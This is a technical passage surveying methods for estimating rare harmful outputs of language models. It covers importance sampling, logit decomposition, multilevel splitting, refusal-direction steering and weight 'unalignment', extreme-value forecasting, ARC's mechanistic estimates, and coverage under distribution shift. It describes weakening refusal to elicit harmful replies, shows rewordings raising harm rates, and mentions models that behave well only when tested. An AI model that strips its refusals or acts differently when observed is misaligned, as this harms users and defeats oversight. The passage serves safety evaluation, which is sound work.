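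Wu and Hilton built Q in two ways. Independent-token search uses gradients to measure how much each token at each position raises the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more frequent. It draws the token at each position separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination, such as two matching tokens at the end of the input. Random-walk search changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs on which the target's logit is high, so it can find such combinations.

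The estimate is correct on average if Q gives some probability to every input that triggers the event, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the event has probability 10⁻⁵, with one kind of input contributing 10⁻⁶ and another contributing 9 × 10⁻⁶. If Q almost never produces the second kind, most estimates will be close to 10⁻⁶, ten times too low. The average over many estimates is correct only because the rare draws of the second kind get very large weights. If the search finds no triggering input, the estimate is zero.

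Finding a triggering input can be much harder than estimating how common such inputs are. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but one can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the function's output as random. For this reason, they also try methods that use activations and don't need a triggering input.

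### Quadratic logit decomposition

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) uses the final activation, from which the model calculates its logits. It first whitens the activations, rescaling and rotating them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. It then splits each activation into a part a, along a direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b.

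The method combines every a with every b from n real activations to make n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these combinations for which the target token would be the model's top output. With 65,536 activations, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but a sorting step avoids checking them one by one.

Suppose a and b are independent, and the target wins only when each is in its top thousandth. This event has probability 10⁻⁶ and will probably not appear in 65,536 runs. But about 66 runs will have a high enough a, and about 66 will have a high enough b. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 are successes, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, as it should be. The method loses this advantage if the event depends entirely on a one-in-a-million value of a, because the sample probably doesn't contain that value.

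The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is always a². Then a and b are uncorrelated, and a = 0 never occurs with b = 1, but recombining them would give that pair a probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or 22%. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with more samples only up to a point, and remained worse than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

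### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly common. It needs a score that shows how close a case is to the event, and a series of rising thresholds. The probability of the event is then the product of the probabilities of passing each threshold, given that the case passed the one before. If there are six thresholds and one case in ten passes each, the product is

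0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

With 1,000 independent cases at each level, or 6,000 in total, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million cases to match that error. The hard part is producing new cases that pass the previous threshold but otherwise follow the original distribution.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, do this with activations, which they can change gradually, unlike text. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. The method has four steps:

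1. Collect 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs and whiten them. A few entries of the raw activations vary far more than the rest, so without whitening, no single step size would suit every direction.
2. Fit a distribution π to the whitened activations. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each coordinate, because it gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian does.
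3. Start with 2,000 activations, set the threshold so that the top 40% pass, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. Then set a higher threshold and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

Each proposed step has the form

u′ = u + h × (gradient of log π at u) + √(2h) × random noise,

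where u is the whitened activation and h sets the step size. The gradient pulls the activation towards regions that are common under π, while the rising threshold forces it towards the target token. A further accept-or-reject rule ensures that, after enough steps, the copies follow π among the activations above the threshold. With 40% passing each level, it takes about 23 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

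### How the estimates compare

Wu and Hilton ranked the two input searches above QLD on average in all three models. However, many of the raw estimates were zero, which their error measure could not handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting the curve requires reference probabilities for other tokens, which a developer would not have in practice.

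Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without this adjustment. They scored each estimate with a penalty that stays finite at zero and can be made harsher for underestimates than for overestimates. The equal version penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. The harsher version penalizes the low estimate nearly five times as much as the high one, and the ratio rises to roughly 170 when the estimates are off by a factor of 1,000. These ratios ignore a small correction for zeros. The table shows average penalties, which are comparable only within a row.

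| Model | Penalty | Independent-token search | Random-walk search | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | Equal | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | Heavier for underestimates | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | Equal | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | Heavier for underestimates | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | Equal | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| | Heavier for underestimates | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

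The input searches did badly because they often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did worse than QLD under the heavier penalty because a few of its estimates were thousands of times too low. The near tie in the 2-layer model comes from a single input distribution, the hexadecimal strings. Without it, splitting would average about 19 and QLD about 52 under the equal penalty.

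A developer who mainly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer QLD, but its tendency to overestimate is not a reliable safety margin. The method does not guarantee overestimates, and its high average penalties in the two larger models show that it sometimes gave serious underestimates.

The reference values are uncertain. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. If it occurred exactly four times, the 95% interval for its probability would be about 0.25 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD in every model under the equal penalty. Splitting still did better in all three models on tokens that occurred between 50 and 200 times, so its advantage on rare events is probably real.

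Splitting also uses a lot of computation. According to Parulekar and Liu's figures for the 2-layer model, one estimate takes about as many operations as 7.6 million ordinary runs. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ would occur about eight times in that many runs, and the same runs could be used for every target token. Splitting should compare better in large models, because it recalculates only the last step of the model, however many layers come before it.

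### Why these estimates have no confidence level

A binomial bound comes with a limit on how often its procedure can go wrong. None of the estimates above has such a limit, and running a method again doesn't provide one. When Parulekar and Liu repeated splitting five times per token, the estimates typically agreed to within about 25%. But the errors had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude across tokens, so an error bar based on repeated runs would have been far too narrow.

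The main reason is that splitting estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution π, not under D. The 65,536 activations used to fit π provide very little information about one-in-a-billion activations, and two distributions can look similar near the centre but differ greatly in the tails. The chance of a value more than six units above the centre is about 10⁻⁹ for a standard Gaussian and about 0.0009 for the Student-t distribution that Parulekar and Liu used, nearly a million times higher.

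They tested how much this choice matters on 12 target tokens for the hexadecimal strings. With a Gaussian, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With a Student-t distribution, that number fell to six at ten degrees of freedom, one at five and none at three. The choice made little difference for two other input distributions. The Student-t version also treats the coordinates as independent, so it can miss cases where several become extreme together. A version that allowed for this removed the one large underestimate left at five degrees of freedom.

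A developer estimating an unknown probability would have no reference value for checking which distribution is right. The fitted distribution also gives some probability to activations that no text can produce, a problem that proofs over boxes share. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their method as a way to estimate risk empirically, not to certify safety.

Importance sampling avoids the fitted distribution, but it can't provide the same guarantee from fewer draws without other assumptions. For any sampling distribution Q the developer chooses, some part of D that has a probability of one in a million under D has at most that probability under Q. If all the failures are in that part, a million draws from Q have at least a 37% chance of missing them, just as a million draws from D would. Importance sampling can need fewer draws when the developer knows where failures are likely to be,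 but the bound then depends on that knowledge being correct.

### An illustration with harm and refusal

The event "harm feature active, refusal feature inactive" fits the same framework. What follows is an illustration, not an experiment that any of these studies carried out. Define the score of a prompt as

s(x) = the smaller of a(x) − t_A and t_B − b(x).

Apart from ties at the thresholds, the score is positive exactly when the prompt violates the relation. The four toy activations in the first table of the running example have scores of −0.3, −1.3, −0.9 and 1.3. Of the three that satisfy the relation, the first comes closest to violating it.

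Splitting could start from the one in 10,000 prompts on which the harm feature is active, then select for lower refusal strength in stages. Suppose that one in ten of these prompts has a refusal strength below 2.5, one in ten of those is below 2.0, and one in ten of those is at or below the threshold of 1.5. The violation rate is then 0.1³, or one in 1,000, among prompts that activate the harm feature, and 10⁻⁷ among all prompts.

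If the developer moves activations instead of rewriting prompts, the estimate will be positive even for a relation that no prompt violates, because a Student-t distribution gives some probability to every region of activation space, including those where the relation fails. Searching over prompts avoids this, but importance sampling requires each prompt's probability under D, which a log of user traffic doesn't provide. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution. The estimate would then apply to that model's prompts.

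QLD would be a particularly poor choice because its independence assumption could erase the relation. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, both strengths are 3 on harmful prompts, and they vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 on all the others. The relation practically never fails. But harmful prompts are so rare that the overall correlation between the two strengths is only about 0.02, and whitening changes very little. If the method then split off the refusal direction, it would combine a harmful prompt's harm strength with an ordinary prompt's refusal strength, so nearly every harmful prompt would appear to violate the relation.

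### Rare replies to a single prompt

A chatbot's replies are usually partly random, so even one fixed prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate this chance by importance sampling over replies. They partly remove the refusal direction from the model's activations while it generates text, a form of activation steering, which makes harmful replies more common. They then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. A harmful reply with probability 0.02 under the steered model and 0.000002 under the original counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful reply.

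Steering too hard produces replies that the original model would almost never write, which makes the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the steered and original models' predictions, and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose these settings using a tenth of the prompts. A poorly chosen refusal direction would make the estimate noisier, but the weights would still correct for it on average, so the method doesn't require the direction to actually represent refusal.

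Tests on five open models and 313 harmful requests compared the steered estimates with the rate of harmful replies among 10,000 ordinary replies per request. The steered estimates matched these reference rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. However, even a reference rate of 0.1% rests on only ten harmful replies, which gives a 95% interval of 0.05–0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 replies was harmful, so it can't show whether the method works for much rarer events. Errors by the language model that judged the replies affect both estimates, so the comparison would not reveal them.

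Small changes in wording had a large effect. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, raised it to 28%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the risk from other prompts with the same meaning.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended importance sampling to rarer events. They point out that steering methods need examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune the altered model, and that these examples can themselves be too rare to collect easily. They instead change the model's weights by gradient descent to increase a smooth measure that rises as the event becomes more likely. A second term keeps the altered model close to the original, and becomes stronger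 when a few replies start to dominate the importance weights.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, as rare as 10⁻⁹, in GPT-2 small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. They chose events whose probabilities they could check independently. The easiest to verify were whether particular tokens appeared. For such events rarer than 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to change the weights. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁶, but not to decide whether a rate is just above or below a limit.

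Activations can also guide the search without changing the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) generates many replies in parallel and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished replies by their internal representations, then copies some and drops others so that more samples come from promising groups, those that look more likely to lead to a failure. Suppose 99 of 100 unfinished replies look harmless and one looks promising, and each represents 1% of the probability. The method might continue 50 copies from each group, weighting each harmless copy by 0.99/50 and each promising copy by 0.01/50.

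The total weight of the harmful replies at the end is an unbiased estimate, however badly the representations predict harm. Poor grouping only wastes runs, whereas a poor fit in activation-space splitting changes the answer. But an unbiased estimate can still mislead, since a method that returns zero 99% of the time and 10⁻⁴ the rest of the time is unbiased for a probability of 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimates approach a normal distribution around the true value as the number of parallel replies grows without limit, but this doesn't bound the error for any particular number of replies.

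### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how dangerous the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than its developer tested. The method measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. It then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities using extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample change as the sample grows.

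The extrapolation assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹, or one time in ten, for the worst of 100,000.

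Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They report that this figure was 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts.

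The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A smaller test sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the worst prompts already had fairly high probabilities.

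The forecast assumes that the straight-line pattern holds for untested prompts, much as using the Student-t distribution requires an assumption about unseen activations. The line is also fitted to only ten values, so the forecast can change considerably with the choice of test prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest that their steered estimates could replace the fixed sentences. This would improve the measurements used in the forecast, but it would not show whether the pattern holds for untested prompts.

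## Probabilities derived from a model's weights

All the estimates in the previous section begin by running a model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, hopes to calculate the same probabilities from the weights instead. Its approach lies between proof and sampling. Like a proof, it works through the network's calculations step by step. A proof would need to bound the worst case, but ARC makes a default assumption, such as that two events are independent, and keeps it until someone finds structure that shows it is wrong.

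### Default assumptions instead of worst cases

ARC supported the research on compact proofs, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. The obstacle is the structureless noise that also weakens compact proofs. Dismissing this noise would require proving that it follows no pattern, which is usually very hard.

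A heuristic explanation assumes there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we can estimate without a proof that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC now calls estimates made this way mechanistic estimates. New evidence about patterns can change these estimates, but it can't invalidate a valid proof.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. A circuit outputs "true" if x₁ and x₂ are both true and x₂ and x₃ are both true. If each input is true half the time, each pair is true with probability 1/4, and treating the pairs as independent gives 1/16 for the whole circuit. Accounting for x₂ being in both pairs raises the estimate to the correct value, 1/8.

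In the running example, the default assumption of independence would be far too pessimistic. If the refusal feature were active on 1% of all prompts and independent of the harm feature, the relation would fail on 99% of the prompts where the harm feature is active. To correct this estimate, the explanation would have to identify the weights through which the harm feature raises the refusal feature's activation.

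Assuming independence can also make a catastrophe seem far less likely than it is. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, too low to measure by sampling the catastrophe itself. If one hidden cause instead produced all three conditions together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

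### Max-of-K and surprise accounting

ARC tested the idea on the Max-of-K transformer, the small model that picks the largest of K numbers. ARC's explanation of the model roughly follows one of the compact proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

In the earlier example, the sum of the 10,000 leftover terms has a standard deviation of 1 if their signs are random. If the part of the model that we understand scores the right answer 3 points above a rival, a worst-case proof can't show that the right answer wins, but a heuristic explanation gives the rival only about a 0.13% chance of winning.

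An explanation may fit well only because someone adjusted it to fit. Surprise accounting penalises this by adding two quantities, both measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. Every arbitrary choice or unexplained coincidence in an explanation adds to the explanation's surprise.

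Suppose, for simplicity, that a Max-of-K model answers all 16.8 million possible inputs correctly. With no explanation, each correct answer is one of 64 equally likely numbers and has a surprise of 6 bits, for a total of about 100 million bits. An explanation that gives each answer a 99.9% chance of being correct reduces the total to about 24,000 bits. Checking every input separately would reduce it to zero, but the checks would explain nothing because they would take 100 million bits, as many as having no explanation.

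ARC's smaller example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each possible input. Noticing that the last gate is an "or", which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces it to 23 bits. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

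### Cumulant propagation through a small network

ARC's main method for calculating these estimates is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. Cumulants of several variables also describe how those variables vary together, as covariance does for two. All cumulants above the second are zero for a Gaussian.

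A hypothetical network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Its neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. The first layer calculates z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
2. ReLU turns these into h₁ and h₂. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after ReLU is μΦ(a) + σφ(a), where a = μ/σ, φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability of a value below a. Here, this gives a mean of 0.399 for each neuron. A similar formula gives a variance of 0.341.
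3. The next neuron adds them: s = h₁ + h₂. Its mean is 0.798 and its variance is 0.682.
4. The network applies ReLU to s. If we treat s as Gaussian, the formula from step 2 gives a mean of 0.871.

The true answer is 0.798. Neither h₁ nor h₂ can be negative, so s can't be either, and the second ReLU changes nothing. The estimate is too high because a Gaussian with this mean and variance would be negative 17% of the time.

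The third cumulant corrects part of the error. For s, it is κ₃ = 0.653, which reflects a long tail of high values. The correction to the mean is

−κ₃ × a × φ(a) / (6σ²) = −0.039.

This lowers the estimate to 0.833 and roughly halves the error. Using the fact that s can't be negative would eliminate the error without further cumulants.

Tracking higher-order cumulants takes much more computation, because a layer of n neurons has about n² covariances and n³ third-order cumulants. But in a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly Gaussian and the first few cumulants are enough.

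### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this into a theorem about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron in the next layer. The weights are drawn at random, and the goal is to estimate that particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

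Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach an error of about ε. Each run takes about n² operations in a network of width n, so the total number of operations is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes a number of operations proportional to n/ε², a factor of n fewer. The theorem requires a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions, and a target error ε of at most about 1/n. It describes what happens as the width grows, and the error is an average over random networks.

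In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the method outperformed sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised the code.

The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3 in a four-layer network, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. If none of that many runs produced the event, they would show only that its probability is at most about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. The cumulant method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities near two in a million, and it was more accurate than the alternatives they tested for probabilities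 down to about two in a hundred million.

#### Deeper networks

Errors build up from layer to layer. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) calculates means and variances exactly for networks with one hidden layer, but also constructs a network with more layers on which the method fails. Exact calculation is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the assignments that satisfy a logical formula.

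In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd held a contest to find better methods for random networks. ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Among the entries that contestants described publicly, however, improved forms of sampling beat cumulant methods, according to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey. The benefit of ARC's own third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32.

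However, the leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published one, and their creators had not explained how those entries worked. Some published entries combined the two approaches, using calculated averages inside the network to correct the sampling error. One correction improved accuracy by a factor of 2.4. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the second phase, which used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Greater width and less depth should both favour cumulant methods.

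### Trained networks

Keeping only the first few cumulants is harder to justify after training, because training can make a high-order pattern important, such as one that involves many neurons at once, and the method would ignore it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares explaining a trained network to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

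ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows that deriving probabilities from a model's weights is far from working. It presents tiny networks that ARC trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly equal |
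| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions in which the output is linear. In two of them, the network weights the two numbers equally to within about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, and ARC thinks the analysis is plausibly a full understanding of the network.

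The same approach fails for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what several neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but couldn't use this to estimate accuracy well. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described doing as well as sampling on such models as surprisingly difficult.

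ARC also reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights, but it had not solved even this case.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. More precisely, it says that every type of network has an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation of roughly the same length or shorter. In the time it takes to run the network about m times, the estimator achieves

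mean squared error ≤ variance of the output / m,

which is the error from sampling m random inputs. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and averages the error over them.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term with no formal definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked. Sampling would suggest an average close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2ⁿ until it was given an explanation of the pattern. The rule disregards even evidence this strong because it is meant for models that might behave well only when they detect a test.

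#### The argument for it

Suppose a circuit has 100 true-or-false inputs, and the default assumptions predict that it outputs "true" half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, which is too large to be a coincidence across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. ARC argues that the difference must therefore have a reason, and that an explanation can include it.

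The reason might be that several gates share an input, as in the circuit with x₂. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output "true" in 49% of the 1,024 possible cases. The estimator can then check all 1,024. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume that the rest are split evenly, which is still slightly better than sampling. ARC expects larger gains in trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

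#### Objections and replies

An explanation may exist but be too hard to find. In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. But he thinks finding explanations for neural networks is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

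The structure might also be too hard to find from the weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, proposes building up the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears. This could work for a developer, but not for an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights. An auditor might also be unable to check a developer's explanation, since ARC doesn't require explanations to be verifiable.

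No formula describes what real users will write. The same account therefore proposes learning the input distribution from samples and analysing only the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. That seems reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers choose their prompts to cause failures. Sampling the inputs also brings sampling error back into the estimate.

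Finally, an estimate can be badly wrong if its independence assumptions fail. ARC accepts this but replies that whenever the assumptions fail, there is a further explanation that would correct the estimate. Even if that is true, a developer who has not found the explanation gets no warning that it is missing. According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

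### No sampling error, but no bound

A mechanistic estimate for a known input distribution has no sampling error, so it needs no failure probability δ. But it isn't a bound, because the true probability can be higher or lower by any amount if the estimator's assumptions are wrong. Giving the estimator more time doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate, whereas a larger random sample always tightens a binomial bound if the share of violations stays the same.

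Proving that the assumptions hold closely enough would turn the estimate into a guarantee. The theorem on random networks partly does this. For example, if the root mean squared error over random networks is 0.01, then at most 1% of those networks have an error of 0.1 or more. But that 1% is a probability over the random choice of weights, and a trained model's weights don't come from that distribution. The theorem also omits the constants needed to calculate the error for a particular width.

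A developer could test a mechanistic estimate of the violation rate by using the same method to estimate the probability of more common events, such as the harm feature being active, and comparing the results with frequencies measured by sampling. Poor agreement would be a good reason to reject the method, but good agreement would be weaker evidence in its favor, because its assumptions could hold for common prompts and fail for the rare ones that break the relation.

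## How distribution shift weakens each guarantee

A statistical guarantee holds for one input distribution and one fixed model, and deployment can change both. Four kinds of change matter:

- The mix of inputs changes, for example when harmful requests become more common.
- The relation between features changes, so that prompts with the same harm strength now have lower refusal strengths.
- The developer updates the model, which gives the same prompt a different activation.
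- Someone searches for inputs that cause a failure and sends those.

If the model stays fixed, the relation between harm strength and refusal strength can change only if the mix of prompts changes, because a given prompt always produces the same two strengths. For example, if prompts with a harm strength of 3.6 have lower refusal strengths this month than last month, the mix of prompts with that harm strength has changed.

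### How far a rare failure rate can rise

Let D be the tested distribution, with violation rate v, and D′ the distribution in use, with violation rate v′. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Violating the relation is an event, so

v′ ≤ v + d.

Suppose the tested violation rate is 10⁻⁶, and harmful prompts then rise from 0.01% of traffic to 1%. The total variation distance between the old and new traffic is about 0.01, and the violation rate can rise by at most that distance, so it could be as high as about 1%, ten thousand times the tested rate. This bound is useless for rare events, but it can't be tightened without more information, because a different shift of the same size could add only prompts that violate the relation. To keep the bound at 2 × 10⁻⁶, the developer would have to show that the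 distance is at most 10⁻⁶.

A limit on the density ratio is more useful. If no prompt is more than W times as likely under D′ as under D, then, summing over the prompts that violate the relation,

v′ = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ W × D(x) = W × v.

In the same example, harmful prompts became 100 times as common and no other prompts became more common, so W is 100 and the violation rate is at most 10⁻⁴. The true rate equals this bound if only harmful prompts violate the relation and the mix of harmful prompts stays the same. The conditional violation rate then stays at 1%, which is another reason to prefer a conditional guarantee.

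The density ratio is infinite if D′ contains prompts that D could never produce. Suppose a new way of phrasing harmful requests makes up 0.01% of traffic, and the relation fails on half of these prompts. The violation rate is then

0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

A service that receives a million prompts a day would go from one violation a day to about 51. The new phrasing would be easy to miss, because a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it.

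The total variation and density-ratio bounds apply to the average of any score between 0 and 1, so they also cover the fidelity of a causal explanation. Changing the interventions counts as a shift in that case too. A mechanistic estimate has the advantage that the developer can recalculate it for D′ without new samples, but this requires a formal description of D′.

### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

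Researchers have relaxed the exchangeability assumption in three main ways, which require different knowledge and give different guarantees.

#### Weighting by the density ratio

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration error by how common its input is in the new data relative to the calibration data. The new input's weight is assigned to an infinite error. For 99% coverage, the prediction interval's half-width q is the smallest value for which errors up to q carry at least 99% of the total weight.

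Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration prompts are in English and 100 are in other languages, but new traffic is half English. The error on each English prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the error on each other prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Coverage is then still at least 99% on average if the weights are right, the calibration distribution can produce every kind of new prompt, and the distribution of refusal strength for a given input has not changed.

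Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of new measurements without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between calibration sets, because a few heavily weighted examples mattered most. A common formula for the effective sample size is

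(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the language example, this gives about 360, so the 1,000 prompts are about as useful as 360 from the new distribution. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies coverage for the one calibration set that a developer has. Its bounds depend on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio minus 1, rather than on the largest ratio. They also depend on the average ratio over the part of the new data where the ratio is highest. That part has the same probability as the allowed miss rate.

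When a language model is fixed, its refusal strength for a complete prompt can't change, so the last of the three conditions holds automatically. The weights are hard to find, though, because most long prompts occur only once, and nobody can estimate how much more common a particular one has become. This ratio is easy to estimate for a summary of the prompt, such as its language or topic, but the prompts within a topic may have changed too. Wang and colleagues also note that similar wording is often a poor guide to what determines a model's reliability.

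Angelopoulos and colleagues describe similar weights for label shift, in which outcome proportions change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not. These weights would suit a service where harmful requests become more common but otherwise stay the same.

#### Bounding the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't require a density ratio. The developer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, and the loss of coverage is at most

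(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole dataset and a version in which the new example has swapped places with example i. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions that the two examples came from. With 999 equally weighted prompts and a distance of 0.01, coverage could fall from 99% to about 97%, which would triple the miss rate.

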